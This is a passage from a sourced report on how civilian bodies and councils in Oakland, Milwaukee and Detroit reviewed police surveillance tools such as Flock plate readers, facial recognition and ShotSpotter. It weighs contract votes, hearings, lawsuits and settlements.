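The 2022 dispute was over how police could use plate readers and how long they could keep the data. Sheng Thao, then the council's president pro tempore, negotiated with Police Chief LeRonne Armstrong and the commission's chair, Brian Hofer. The resulting policy let police keep data for six months and required quarterly reports on whether police were following the law, according to the City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao works with Chief, Privacy Commission, and Council*. The council passed the policy on October 18.

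Armstrong said the deal would let police do their job and also protect privacy, and Hofer said it put meaningful guardrails on the technology. Both statements come from a press release by Thao's office, where praise is expected. Thao was running for mayor in an election three weeks later, which gave her a good reason to want a public agreement between police and privacy advocates.

Still, this is probably the clearest example of the commission changing how Oakland police used a technology. The chief described the deal as an agreement between the department and the commission. Police kept the cameras but had to accept a six-month limit and regular reports. The limit was fairly loose compared with the 30 days in Fresno's draft.

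### The Flock proposal

The California Highway Patrol owns about 290 Flock license plate readers in Oakland, and city police have used them since 2024 under an agreement with the patrol. In 2025 that contract was ending, and police wanted their own two-year, $2.25 million deal with Flock, Local News Matters reported.

The plan would keep the existing readers and add 40 cameras that operators can steer and zoom, in places such as downtown, Chinatown and Jack London Square. Residents and businesses could connect their own security cameras, and a Flock platform called FlockOS would combine the footage. The resolution also waived competitive bidding, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Camera*. Police told a council committee that they had found only one other supplier able to work at this scale, and that switching would be expensive.

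The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) shows that the new camera policy was on the agenda by May 2025, and the commission voted in October. If the 90-day clock started in May, police could have gone to the council without a recommendation, but they waited. Unlike Berkeley's board, the commission had months to study the proposal.

The commission voted 4–2 to recommend rejection. Members worried about data sharing and doubted that they could trust Flock with sensitive information, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, which relied mainly on an advocacy group opposed to the deal.

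Two commissioners resigned in November, including Hofer, who also runs a privacy nonprofit called Secure Justice. He sued the city on November 17, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). In the suit, he accuses police of improperly sharing plate reader data, according to Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*. Police said they had blocked agencies outside California from their Flock data since they began using the cameras.

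Hofer gave up an advisory vote by resigning, but the ordinance lets any resident sue. A court, unlike the commission, can order the police to change what they do.

### How the council approved it

The council's Public Safety Committee took up the contract the day after Hofer sued. The clerk counted 139 speakers, according to The Oakland Observer (2025), a local reporter's account of council meetings. The committee split 2–2, with Ken Houston and Charlene Wang in favor and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown against. The tie only kept the committee from sending the proposal forward, though several news reports called it a rejection.

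Many people expected an amended version to come back to the same committee. Instead, the Rules and Legislation Committee put the contract straight on the full council's agenda, according to Piedmont Exedra. On December 16 the council heard 145 speakers, both for and against the contract, and approved it 7–1, with Fife opposed.

Brown had opposed the contract in committee but voted for it in December, after proposing amendments with Wang. This is the best evidence that the review and the public opposition had an effect. But the contract would still have passed 6–2 without Brown's support, so the amendments may have done more to make supporters comfortable with the contract than to win the vote.

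The reported conditions were:

- Police could not share data with immigration authorities, or with other states investigating reproductive or gender-affirming care.
- Any new data sharing needed two separate approvals.
- Independent auditors would check compliance. Piedmont Exedra reported five audits over two years, while Particle News reported quarterly audits.
- Flock would pay financial penalties for data breaches or unauthorized disclosures.
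- The city would have to seek competing bids within 18 months.

The council approved the contract, which the commission had asked it to reject. The bans and the approval rule address the commission's concern about data sharing fairly directly. The audits and penalties only partly address its doubts about Flock, because they work only after someone notices a problem. None of the conditions reduced the amount of data police could collect, and the council authorized the 290 readers, the 40 new cameras and the private video feeds as police had proposed.

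It is hard to say how many of these conditions the city would have imposed without the commission. Eight cities had paused or canceled Flock contracts between that summer and November 1, according to an NBC News count that Oakland North cited, so councilmembers had other reasons to worry about the company. A contract of this size, with the bidding rules waived, would almost certainly have needed a council vote anyway. The ordinance added a public review months before that vote and a formal recommendation that opponents could cite before the council.

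The conditions spread beyond Oakland. The City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026) described the penalties in Berkeley's proposed Flock contract as copying the framework that Oakland's council had approved.

### The case for the cameras

Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that the readers had helped police make 98 arrests and recover 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. Urquiza said their main purpose was deterrence and pointed to a large fall in homicides and carjackings. Oakland had 509 sworn officers, while a study the council released that April recommended 877.

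The staffing argument is strong. The city could not hire several hundred officers quickly, and the contract cost about as much as employing a handful of them. Some supporters who spoke were immigrants and owners of small businesses that robbers had targeted. One, Vietnamese immigrant Tuan Ngo, argued that the cameras protected immigrant businesses. The affected public was divided, and a council that follows its loudest speakers can easily miss people who want more policing.

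The crime figures are weaker evidence. Homicides were falling in many American cities at the time, including some without plate readers, so the drop in Oakland does not show that the cameras deterred anyone. The readers recorded about 638 million plates in 2025, or around 6,000 per camera per day. If the arrests came at a steady pace, that is roughly one arrest for every nine million plates. Most records are brief and nobody looks at them, and a single arrest for a violent crime can matter a great deal. But the figures do not show how many of the 98 arrests police would have made without the cameras.

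Councilmembers Janani Ramachandran and Zac Unger admitted that the plan was imperfect but considered it necessary for public safety. Ramachandran, who had been skeptical of Flock, said "we really need this". This is a legitimate way to apply the ordinance's test, under which the council must weigh benefits against costs but does not have to adopt the commission's view.

### An approved contract that nobody signed

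Oakland's council authorizes contracts, but the city administrator signs them. Police confirmed in August 2026 that the administrator had still not signed the Flock contract, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an Oakland Review of Books interview with the writer of The Oakland Observer, who had been asking regularly since March.

Police were still using the 290 readers, probably under the old agreement with the Highway Patrol. The 40 extra cameras and the private video feeds, which residents opposed, had not arrived, although police had told the council they needed them to keep reducing crime. The new audits and penalties, which were meant to make the expansion acceptable, were probably not in force either, because they were terms of the unsigned contract.

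Nobody has publicly explained the delay. The Observer mentioned two theories: that the city is waiting for the outcome of pending litigation, or that Flock will not put in writing what it promised in public. If the litigation is the reason, the right to sue has delayed the expansion longer than the commission's 4–2 vote did. If Flock is resisting the terms, the council's conditions have caused the delay. There may also be a more routine cause inside the city administration.

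Meanwhile the cameras came up for their annual review, and in June 2026 the commission voted favorably on the same 290 readers it had worried about in October. One reason may be that the October vote was about a new contract, more cameras and private video feeds, while the June vote was about a year's use of the existing readers. The commission's membership had also changed. Only three of the seven people serving in September 2025 took part in June 2026.

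Four weeks later the commission's agenda included a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing groups had accessed Oakland's Flock data without authorization. One was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police agencies. The alleged access would violate SB 34, the state law that restricts sharing of plate reader data. The agenda gives no finding, but in June the commission had relied on a police report when it told the council that civil rights were safeguarded.

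Police had told commissioners in June that they reviewed each outside request for plate data, verified who was asking and refused bulk requests. The Oakland Observer's writer said that dozens of agencies, including some in other states, could access the data by filling in an online form. Both accounts could be true if agencies use the form to make requests and police decide what to release. Checking that would require the access logs, not just a written annual report.

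In July a council committee had to consider whether the city should keep each of eight police technologies, including the license plate readers. The written comments in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* were overwhelmingly against Flock. Several objected that police wanted to search the system for more reasons, including reckless driving and welfare checks. The commission's June minutes mention only data sharing in illegal dumping cases, so commissioners may not have discussed the wider list, or the minutes may have left it out. The readers were still in use in late August.

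### Volunteers who depend on police reports

The commissioners are unpaid volunteers. The ordinance gives them no staff of their own and no right to inspect a system themselves, so they rely on departments' impact and annual reports, plus whatever they and residents find out in their spare time. A report may include the number of data breaches and complaints, but the commissioners can't check whether the department missed any.

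Annual reports sometimes arrive late or wait a long time for review. Reports for 2024 were on the agenda in May 2025, and some were still waiting in September, when two of the nine seats were vacant, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). Departments can ask for one extension of up to 60 days. By the time a report reaches the council, police may be well into another year of using the technology.

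The 2021 amendments show that the city knew how slow the process was. They let a department wait to submit paperwork for another existing technology until the commission has finished with the last one. This limits how many documents the volunteer commissioners must review at once, but a backlog then delays the review of tools that police are already using. The city can keep using those tools until the council votes on them.

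Administrative support also looks thin. According to the July 2026 agenda, staff will pass written comments to "the Selection Panel", apparently wording left over from another city body. One of the agenda's phone numbers for people who need an interpreter is missing its last four digits. These mistakes are small, but they make it harder for residents to take part, and those who need an interpreter are among the people most worried about immigration enforcement.

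Vacancies are a bigger problem because, as in San Diego, the 90-day limit applies even when the commission lacks a quorum. The July agenda listed six commissioners, and a quorum was five, so two absences would have canceled the meeting.

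## Milwaukee's facial recognition ban after a public hearing

On February 6, 2026, Milwaukee's police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned his department from using facial recognition. The night before, residents and members of the city's Fire and Police Commission had spent hours criticizing the technology. Nobody had voted to require the ban. The commission had lost its power over police policy in 2023, and Milwaukee had no surveillance ordinance like those in San Diego and Oakland.

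### What the commission could still do

The Fire and Police Commission is a board of seven or nine citizens. The mayor appoints them, and the Common Council, the city's 15-member legislature, confirms them. Until 2023 the commission could write police policy itself, a power that few American cities give to civilians. *My favorite story of 2023* (Blake, 2023) reports that the commission had used this power in recent years to ban chokeholds and "no-knock" warrants.

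In 2023 the state legislature transferred the power to set police policy from the Fire and Police Commission to the police chief. It did so through Act 12, a law that gave Milwaukee a new sales tax and attached a list of unrelated restrictions. The council can suspend or modify a policy only by a two-thirds vote, or ten members. The commission's chair and vice chair quit over the change (CBS 58, *Fire and Police Commission chair and vice chair resign*). Residents also lost a form of notice, because the commission had to adopt policy changes at a public meeting and the chief does not (Jannene, 2023, *Police Pledge Transparency Now That They Have Policymaking Power*).

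In 2026 the commission could still do the following:

- review police operations every year and advise the council on policy
- inspect the department's books and records
- appoint the police chief, approve new officers and rule on discipline
- issue written directives to the chief, based on a review of the department

Wisconsin law requires the chief to carry out a commission directive unless the mayor overrules it in writing. So the commission could have ordered Norman to stop using facial recognition, though the order might not have lasted. The law does not define a directive or distinguish it from a policy, which only the chief can now write. The police union had already won an injunction against a commission policy on releasing body camera footage faster. Mayor Cavalier Johnson had supported police use of facial recognition in 2025.

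No law required police to consult anyone about new technology. When they brought their plan to the commission, Heather Hough, Norman's chief of staff, said this "was not something we had to do as a department". Milwaukee is therefore a weak test of consultation duties, but a better test of what a permanent public body can achieve by questioning a police chief in public.

### The trade with Biometrica

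Hough presented the plan on April 17, 2025. Police would give the data company Biometrica 2.5 million booking photos and get two free licenses for facial recognition software, according to FOX6 News' *MPD details facial recognition technology plans; concerns persist*. She also revealed that detectives were already asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. *Council, Community Groups Oppose MPD's Facial Recognition Plans* (Jannene, 2025) reports two of the cases police gave as examples, a homicide and a sexual assault, both from March 2024. Commissioner Ramon Evans told police that a casino's system had once wrongly identified him.

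Nearly 30 residents testified against the plan that night, according to *Take Action*, a campaign document with scripts for writing to council members. The police kept pursuing the plan after the hearing.

On May 14, council members sent Norman a letter expressing "strong opposition". Jannene listed ten signers, but Biometric Update's *Police use of facial recognition continues to raise public concerns* cited a Milwaukee Journal Sentinel count of 11, and later reports also give 11. WPR's *Milwaukee police might trade mugshots facial recognition technology* reported that the letter asked police to bring the council a written procedure if they went ahead anyway. A week later, a coalition that included the Milwaukee NAACP and the Milwaukee Turners, a local civic group, asked the council to pass an ordinance based on the CCOPS model.

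On July 23, the city's Equal Rights Commission unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution against any police use of facial recognition. Its chair, Tony Snell Rodriguez, wrote to Norman that the potential for harm would remain unacceptably high "even with a formal policy in place".

Meanwhile, the ACLU of Wisconsin was trying to find out how often detectives used facial recognition. After the group had waited five months and threatened to sue, police replied that they did not track facial recognition requests in individual investigations, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, a republished Wisconsin Examiner story. The ACLU then asked about 16 cases that police had used in presentations to promote the technology. In a handful of them, the police reports did not mention facial recognition. By November, the ACLU had learned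 of 18 investigations that relied on searches by neighboring agencies.

### The hearing on February 5

The commission expected to hear about a draft policy. More than 60 residents came, and some stood in the hallway because the city had not set up an overflow room. The meeting lasted about five hours, including more than three hours of public testimony. Every speaker during public comment opposed the technology, according to TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026), though FOX6 News reported that "most" did. Many belonged to groups that had attended meetings on the issue for months, so, as in San Diego, they were not a cross-section of the city.

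Nadiyah Johnson, who runs a local technology organization, said federal tests had found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times more common for Black people. Others feared that federal immigration agents would get access to the data. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told commissioners that the technology had real risks and unproven benefits, and that a city considering it should start with a community-led pilot program.

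Norman spoke after many people had left. He said the draft policy was unfinished and that he was "slow walking" it to hear more views. He wanted to use facial recognition only for leads in violent crimes, and promised that the department would not acquire any system before it had a policy.

Hough asked for credit for disclosing the borrowed searches. About half an hour later, after 10 p.m., Commissioner Krissie Fung asked Inspector Paul Lough whether the practice was continuing. Lough said police were still using it "as needed" and, when Fung asked, confirmed that they were doing so without a written procedure, according to WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech* (2026).

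Questioning also revealed that managers gave detectives verbal instructions on how to use the technology, and that the department's records of searches went back only to 2024, although Hough said the practice had begun before she took her job in late 2022. Norman told the commission that police had used the technology only for violent crime, but nobody could check this for the years before 2024.

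Bree Spencer, who chaired the meeting, said she had not known that police were still borrowing the technology. She said her trust had diminished and called for a moratorium. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Spencer, Fung and a third commissioner, Jeff Spence, openly discussed issuing a directive. They did not vote on one.

The next day the department announced that Norman would ban all its members from using facial recognition and that it would not acquire the technology "at this time". The department still called it useful but said that public trust was "far more valuable". Mayor Johnson told reporters that he respected the commission's decision, although the commission had not made a decision.

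### Why the chief gave way

The council's opposition was nine months old by then and had not stopped the police, but it made issuing a written policy risky for Norman. The council could rewrite the policy immediately, and enough members to do so had already signed the letter. Without a policy, the council had nothing to modify, and detectives could keep asking other agencies for searches. Norman's stated reason for going slowly may well have been sincere, but the delay also let him keep control of the decision. At the hearing, Scott Spiker, who chairs the council's public safety committee, told police it was "time to get off the pot" and finish the policy.

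Fung's question made that arrangement very hard to defend. The police had been telling the public that safeguards would come before any facial recognition system, while using other agencies' systems without written safeguards. Many residents had also testified in April 2025, and police had pressed on. In February, unlike in April, commissioners learned something damaging in front of a full room and began to talk about a binding order.

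The exchange also shows why live questioning can work better than document requests. Fung asked a yes-or-no question of an official who knew the answer and had no time to draft a careful reply. The ACLU's records requests had taken months and produced useful but incomplete information. San Diego's privacy board never got the plate reader company's name by asking in writing.

But commissioners could have found out sooner. In April 2025, Hough had described the borrowed searches in the present tense: "we call on them to help in some cases". Either nobody asked a follow-up question in the next ten months or nobody got a clear answer. Questioning also depends on an official telling the truth. If Lough had said he would need to check, the meeting might have ended with a promise to report back.

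National events probably increased attendance at the hearing. Several speakers talked about the immigration crackdown in neighboring Minnesota, where federal agents had arrested thousands of people and killed two. The department cited "national circumstances" in its announcement. But the council had already expressed fear of federal surveillance in its May 2025 letter, and Norman knew the national news when he defended the technology on February 5. The news cannot explain why he changed course overnight, though it may explain why he expected the pressure to continue.

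The county sheriff's case further supports this explanation. Sheriff Denita Ball signed an agreement of intent with Biometrica in August 2025 and told her community advisory board about it on February 16, ten days after the police ban. On February 27 she dropped the plan, also "at this time". *Sheriff Ball Changes Course on Facial Recognition* (Kilmer, 2026) quotes her as saying that "timing matters, too" and that advocates had raised valid concerns about the use of facial recognition data in the national climate. She gave way to public pressure even though her advisory board had no power to direct her and one county supervisor doubted that the county board could stop her.

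Still, Ball's retreat is not an independent test. The police had just backed down, which made her the only local target. Her contract also needed County Executive David Crowley's signature, and he was waiting for a countywide facial recognition policy before deciding, according to TMJ4's *MKE Co. Sheriff's Office pushing for facial recognition tech as locals respond*. Mike Carriere, a member of her advisory board, told WUWM that he was not sure why she changed her mind. Supervisor Justin Bielinski welcomed the decision but wanted her to explain it in public instead of in a short press statement.

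Norman also gave up little by banning the technology. He had not signed a contract or bought a system, and there was no equipment to remove. Its known use was limited to 18 investigations. By acting first, he avoided a directive that only the mayor could have lifted and kept the power to lift the ban himself.

The admission and the talk of a directive best explain the timing. He probably gave up the technology entirely, instead of offering tighter rules, because he had little to lose by doing so. Milwaukee's dispute over license plate readers later that year supports this explanation.

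### The same commission and the license plate readers

Milwaukee police had 31 Flock cameras under contract. Prosecutors said one officer had used the system 179 times in two months to track a dating partner and that person's ex-partner (FOX6 News, *Milwaukee police Flock cameras; debate over use, new framework*, 2026). The commission opened a review. By September, prosecutors had charged a second officer with abusing the system.

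This scandal was worse than the borrowed searches, and the council was just as concerned. On August 25, twelve of its 15 members asked the commission and the chief to review the cameras and respond to a list of safeguards. They also wanted the commission to hear from the public and recommend changes by September 30. Urban Milwaukee's *Led By Dimitrijevic, Council Demands More Control Over Flock* noted that the council could also consider cutting the funding.

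Six days after the letter became public, Johnson and Norman announced their own restrictions. Only supervisors could search the system, and only for major crimes. Marina Dimitrijevic, the alderwoman who had led the letter, objected that the mayor had skipped the public process and does not control police procedures. She wanted the restrictions written into formal rules (Jannene, 2026, *Council Says Mayor's Flock Changes Don't Settle Debate*). Police said they were working on that.

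Residents again packed a commission meeting in September, this time to demand that the city cancel the contract, FOX6 News' *Milwaukee FPC meeting* reported. In October the police said they planned to renew it. On November 19 the commission took up Fung's resolution recommending that police stop using plate readers altogether. It put off the vote after nearly two hours of debate, according to *Milwaukee Fire and Police Commission stalls vote on license plate reader ban* (2026) from Focal News, a small local site. Commissioner Ruben Burgos argued that plate readers help solve crimes and that the city could replace Flock if Flock was the problem.

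So a similar crowd and a similar council majority got restrictions on plate readers but no ban, which would have made police give up a system they used routinely. The council's letter also asked for safeguards, whereas its 2025 letter had opposed facial recognition outright, and the commission was divided about plate readers. The comparison suggests that a ban is harder to win once police routinely use a system, but these other differences could also explain the outcome.

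### What the union lost and what the city can't measure

The Milwaukee Police Association, the officers' union, said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed" by the ban and wanted safeguards instead. It argued that facial recognition produces leads in violent crime cases and that officers still have to investigate before making an arrest. The union's president, Alex Ayala, said that victims were waiting for justice and that the tool might have helped them, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*.

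The union's objection is serious. In one case that WPR described, detectives searched for a man who appeared in gas station footage, found that he was on parole, and confirmed his identity with his parole officer before arresting him. A check like that reduces the risk of arresting someone because of a false match, as happened in the Detroit cases that Fung and other critics cited. But the department's poor records weaken the union's case. Without a full log, police cannot show how many searches led to the right person, how many led to the wrong one, and how many crimes they would have solved anyway. It is also hard to estimate how much the ban harms victims.

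### How durable the ban is

Norman's ban is voluntary. The department said it would keep working on a policy with the commission, the council, the mayor and the community, and would not use facial recognition until the policy was finished. A spokesperson later told the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service that police could reconsider using it once they had a policy that suited both public safety and public concerns. Morales and Gutierrez's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* reports that Norman had more or less said at the hearing that the technology would eventually become part of police work.

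No outside body has to approve the end of the ban, but once there is a written policy, the council can change it. In June 2026 the council voted unanimously to change a police policy for the first time under Act 12, to guard against possible abuse by immigration agents (Jannene, 2026, *Council Uses Authority To Change Police Policy For First Time*). If Norman issues a policy that allows facial recognition, the council will probably consider rewriting it.

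A CCOPS ordinance would give residents stronger protection because it would also cover borrowed technology. The ACLU of Wisconsin was still urging the council to pass one in March 2026, arguing that police could not be left to regulate themselves. *Council Moves to Take Control Of Police Department Use of Flock Cameras* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the council moved in late October to take control of how police use the cameras. But on December 2, Morales (2026) was still asking what was delaying the city in *Why haven't Milwaukee leaders taken action on Flock cameras?*

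The facial recognition ban appears to have held. The police and the sheriff's office told WUWM in the spring that nothing had changed since February. In September, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported that police no longer used the technology. These reports rest largely on what the agencies say. The commission could check by inspecting the department's records, but an informal request to another agency might not leave much trace.

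Cases that involved searches from before the ban are still in the courts, and the ban does not help those defendants. Some defense lawyers told the ACLU that prosecutors had not disclosed the use of facial recognition, and others who asked how the software worked were told that the information was proprietary. If the police report left out the search and no log exists, a defendant may never learn that police first identified him with the software.

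## Detroit's facial recognition hearings and surveillance law

Critics in Milwaukee cited wrongful arrests in Detroit, where police used facial recognition for about two years before any outside body approved rules for it. Detroit's police board has much more formal power than Milwaukee's, and the city has had a surveillance ordinance since 2021. But the biggest change in how police use the software came after a man they had wrongly arrested sued the city.

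### The contract and the police board

In July 2017 the city council approved a three-year contract worth about $1 million with the software company DataWorks Plus. The contract included software that searches live video for faces, and the city had asked for a system that could handle at least 100 video feeds at once, according to the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. The feeds were to come from Project Green Light, in which gas stations, clinics, churches and schools send their camera footage to police headquarters. The program had more than 500 locations by April 2019. The city did not mention facial recognition on the program's website or in the agreements its partners signed.

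Detroit had no surveillance ordinance then, so the city handled the purchase as an ordinary contract. WXYZ's *New rules over facial recognition approved, but distrust and confusion remain* reports that Police Chief James Craig later denied any secrecy and said his staff had explained the software to the council. Mayor Mike Duggan had also announced in 2016 that facial recognition was "coming next". But residents would have had to follow contract votes closely to object in time, and police had no written rules for the software until July 2018.

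Detroit's city charter gives the Board of Police Commissioners the power to set department policy, in consultation with the chief and with the mayor's approval. Voters elect seven of its 11 members, and the mayor appoints the other four. So, unlike Milwaukee's chief, Detroit's could not adopt a policy alone. But his department could run the software under an internal procedure, and it did not send the board a proposed policy until January 2019. Craig told the board that summer that he would have brought it a policy before asking the council for money if he had expected such a strong reaction, according to Bridge Michigan's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019).

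### What the 2019 hearings changed

For weeks, critics crowded into the board's meetings to argue that the software often misidentifies people of color and would bring constant surveillance to a mostly Black city. In June the board put off a vote, and police withdrew their draft for "technical refinements". In July officers arrested Commissioner Willie Burton, an opponent, after he loudly interrupted a meeting, but released him without charges. Lisa Carter, the board's chair, scolded Burton but said she too would not support the software until its racial bias was fixed, according to Michigan Public's *Duggan gives thumbs-up to police using facial recognition, but not "for surveillance"*.

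Police then submitted a stricter draft. On September 19 the board approved a final version 8–3. The ACLU (2019) criticized the board for taking public comment only after the vote.

The table compares the adopted policy, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), with the earlier rules. Those rules come from the internal procedure that police were following in April 2019, a letter Craig sent the council that month, and the first draft policy.

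| Clause | Before the protests | Adopted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | Procedure: police could connect the software to live cameras, drones and body cameras. First draft: live video only for a credible terrorist threat | No use on live or recorded video, only on still images |
| Crimes covered | Letter: any crime, on reasonable suspicion | Homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion |
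| Immigration | Procedure: no searches based solely on citizenship or place of origin | The same, plus a ban on using the software to assess immigration status |
| Penalties | First draft: possible loss of access, discipline or referral for prosecution | Dismissal for violations, and a review of any misuse for possible crimes |

All four clauses became stricter. Craig said the changes were a response to the protests, but he had reason to sound responsive, and he was under other pressure too. The Georgetown center had just published its report, San Francisco had banned the technology, and state legislators and the Detroit council were considering bans. Still, the testimony probably did change the terms, because the board had already postponed one vote over the public reaction, and a draft that ignored the protests could well have failed.

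Police gave up less on live video than the table suggests. Craig said they had never used it, though the city had paid for the capability. He said in Government Technology's *Detroit Police Offer Facial Recognition Policy Revisions* that federal agencies would lead any terrorism investigation anyway. Limiting the software to certain crimes probably restricted police more. Craig told reporters he had always meant to use it only for violent crime and home invasion, but he had told the council the opposite in his April letter.

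The board's own staff wanted more. Two weeks before the vote, Hicks and White (2019), in *Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5*, asked for several safeguards that the final policy left out or weakened:

- a statement that a facial recognition result does not establish probable cause for an arrest
- reports on whether the department's audits covered accuracy and racial bias
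- a ban on sharing photos or facial recognition information with immigration agencies
- notice to the board, the mayor and council leaders within four hours of any breach of the policy

The board settled for notice of confirmed violations within 24 hours, and only for searches that targeted people for things like their politics, religion or race. Police must report other confirmed violations to the board weekly. On arrests, the adopted policy called a match an investigative lead and required more investigation, but it did not specify how much, which became the most important gap.

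*Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software* (Samsel, 2019) reported that Carter counted at least 23 changes that residents and critics had suggested. Most of the critics, however, wanted no facial recognition at all. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) treats Project Green Light as a case of well-documented participation that produced no change. The system did survive, but participation changed the rules for using it.

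A rejection might not have stopped police from using the software. They had already used it more than 600 times without a policy from the board, and they might have gone back to their internal procedure. The council had more direct leverage because it paid for the contract.

### The 2020 renewal

The contract came up for renewal in the fall of 2020, a few months after the public learned that police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a false match. Residents again spoke against the system, and a majority of the council voted to renew the funding and pay for upgrades, according to WSWS (2021), a socialist news site that opposes the technology.

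Duggan, Craig and the county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, all resisted calls for a ban, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy*. Duggan made the best case for the software in 2019, when he described talking to families of shooting victims who knew that police had a picture of the attacker but could not identify him. But that year Craig could not say how many arrests the software had led to, and he knew of no convictions.

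### The 2021 ordinance and its exceptions

The council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in May 2021. A city department that wants to buy surveillance technology must first give the council a specification report, Detroit's name for an impact report. The department must also post the report online at least 14 days before any council hearing or meeting on the purchase. Residents can comment before the council votes, and the council must apply the test in the ACLU's model bill.

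In other ways the City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) is weaker than the model bill. It sets no deadline for reviewing technology the city already owned, such as the facial recognition software. It does not expressly let residents sue. Police who want to use an approved technology in a way their report did not describe need permission from the Board of Police Commissioners, not the council. The council can also vote by three-quarters to approve a contract with a secrecy clause, and the city then does not have to make the disclosures the ordinance otherwise requires.

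The exigent-circumstances exception lets a department acquire or use technology without these steps. The department must stop within 30 days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes first, but it can ask for repeated extensions of up to 30 days. Police need both the board and the council to agree to an extension. The department must also delete most unrelated data and send the council a written report within 45 days after the emergency ends. It can request a closed session for the council's questions about the report.

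The council never defined "exigent circumstances". Tawana Petty, an activist who had supported the ordinance early on, objected that police could define the term for themselves and then get approval behind closed doors (BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough*). WXYZ reported that others feared police would treat a protest as an emergency. Council member Mary Sheffield, the sponsor, acknowledged that the ordinance contained compromises but called it a step in the right direction.

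When the city defended a purchase in court, it relied on a different clause, which excuses a department from seeking permission for a new make or model that works much like a "previously approved" version.

### ShotSpotter and the missing report

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire and sends the location to police. Detroit first used it in 2020, in parts of two precincts. In 2022 police asked the council for two contracts, worth about $8.5 million in total, to extend the service and expand it to new areas.

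A council committee started discussing the contracts in June 2022, but police had not posted the required report. Residents opposed the plan for months, and council members delayed their votes. The new police chief, James White, blamed "misinformation" and called a town hall, according to Michigan Public (2022). On September 12 the council president asked for the report, and White supplied it two days later. The council approved the extension on September 27, the day before the city put the report online, and approved the expansion on October 11.

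Residents sued in November. The city argued that the ordinance did not apply because police already had ShotSpotter, and that the city had substantially complied anyway. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2023.

In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed part of that ruling. Judge Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, wrote for the majority that "previously approved" means approved under the ordinance itself. Police therefore had to follow the full process for both contracts, and they had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. The appeals decision probably also means the city must put its facial recognition software through the process the next time it contracts for it.

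The residents won little else. The court found the late report detailed enough because the ordinance sets no standard for judging such reports, although the residents' lawyers argued that police had left parts of it blank. The court also said it was "not at all clear that there is any remedy". The majority hesitated to cancel the contracts, partly because police had held many public meetings about the technology. It sent the question of a remedy back to the trial court, along with the city's argument that the residents had sued too late.

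The residents also nearly lost the right to sue. Because the ordinance did not clearly give them that right, they had to show that the surveillance affected them more than other Detroiters. Two of the three judges found it enough that some of the residents lived in a precinct with the microphones. The third dissented on standing, the right to bring a case (Michigan Court of Appeals (2025)).

The city's top lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the ruling did not invalidate the use of ShotSpotter. John Philo, a lawyer for the residents, argued that it was a double standard for courts to be able to cancel a contract if the city breaks its bidding rules but not if it breaks a rule that protects citizen oversight, BridgeDetroit (2025) reported.

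The expansion contract was due to expire on June 30, 2026. That day, after emotional testimony from residents, the council voted 5–4 to renew ShotSpotter for $2.1 million (WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026)). Some members had asked sharp questions about cost and effectiveness (Osborne and Herak's *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate* (2026)). The city had credited the system with 131 arrests and 244 recovered guns, while police oversight groups cited research that it has little effect on crime. The renewal lasts only nine months, so the council will have to decide again by March 2027.

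So far, the ordinance has affected ShotSpotter mainly by giving residents a rule they could enforce, slowly, in court. The council approved the contracts in 2022 and renewed the service in 2026. Opposition at public meetings caused the months of delay in 2022, and the council would have had to vote on contracts of that size even without the ordinance.

Departments do file reports for less controversial purchases. The City of Detroit's *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents* lists one from the fire department, which wanted drones on cables to monitor special events. But more detailed information can be expensive. In 2023 the city quoted BridgeDetroit $23,042 for two months of license plate reader data.

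### Robert Williams and the settlement

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo with an image from the store's security video. His was the first documented wrongful arrest in the United States based on the technology, according to Lin's *Detroit Police Department agrees to limit facial recognition tech*.

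The search took place in March 2019, six months before the board adopted its policy. Shoplifting is not on the policy's list of crimes, so the new rules would have barred the search. The limit that came out of the hearings would probably have spared Williams. The case also shows that police had used the software for nonviolent crime.

The limit could not prevent every false arrest. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking after another false match. The policy allowed searches for robbery, and its general requirement of further investigation did not protect her. That August, Woodruff sued and police drafted a revision that called for "additional investigative efforts to establish probable cause" and more supervision (Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023)).

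Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years, according to Blaze Media's *Detroit Police Department updates its policies around facial recognition technologies*. Police also may not put someone in a photo lineup based on a match alone. The software picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness may easily choose the wrong person from the lineup and seem to confirm the match. Examiners and investigators must also record on forms how they vetted each lead.

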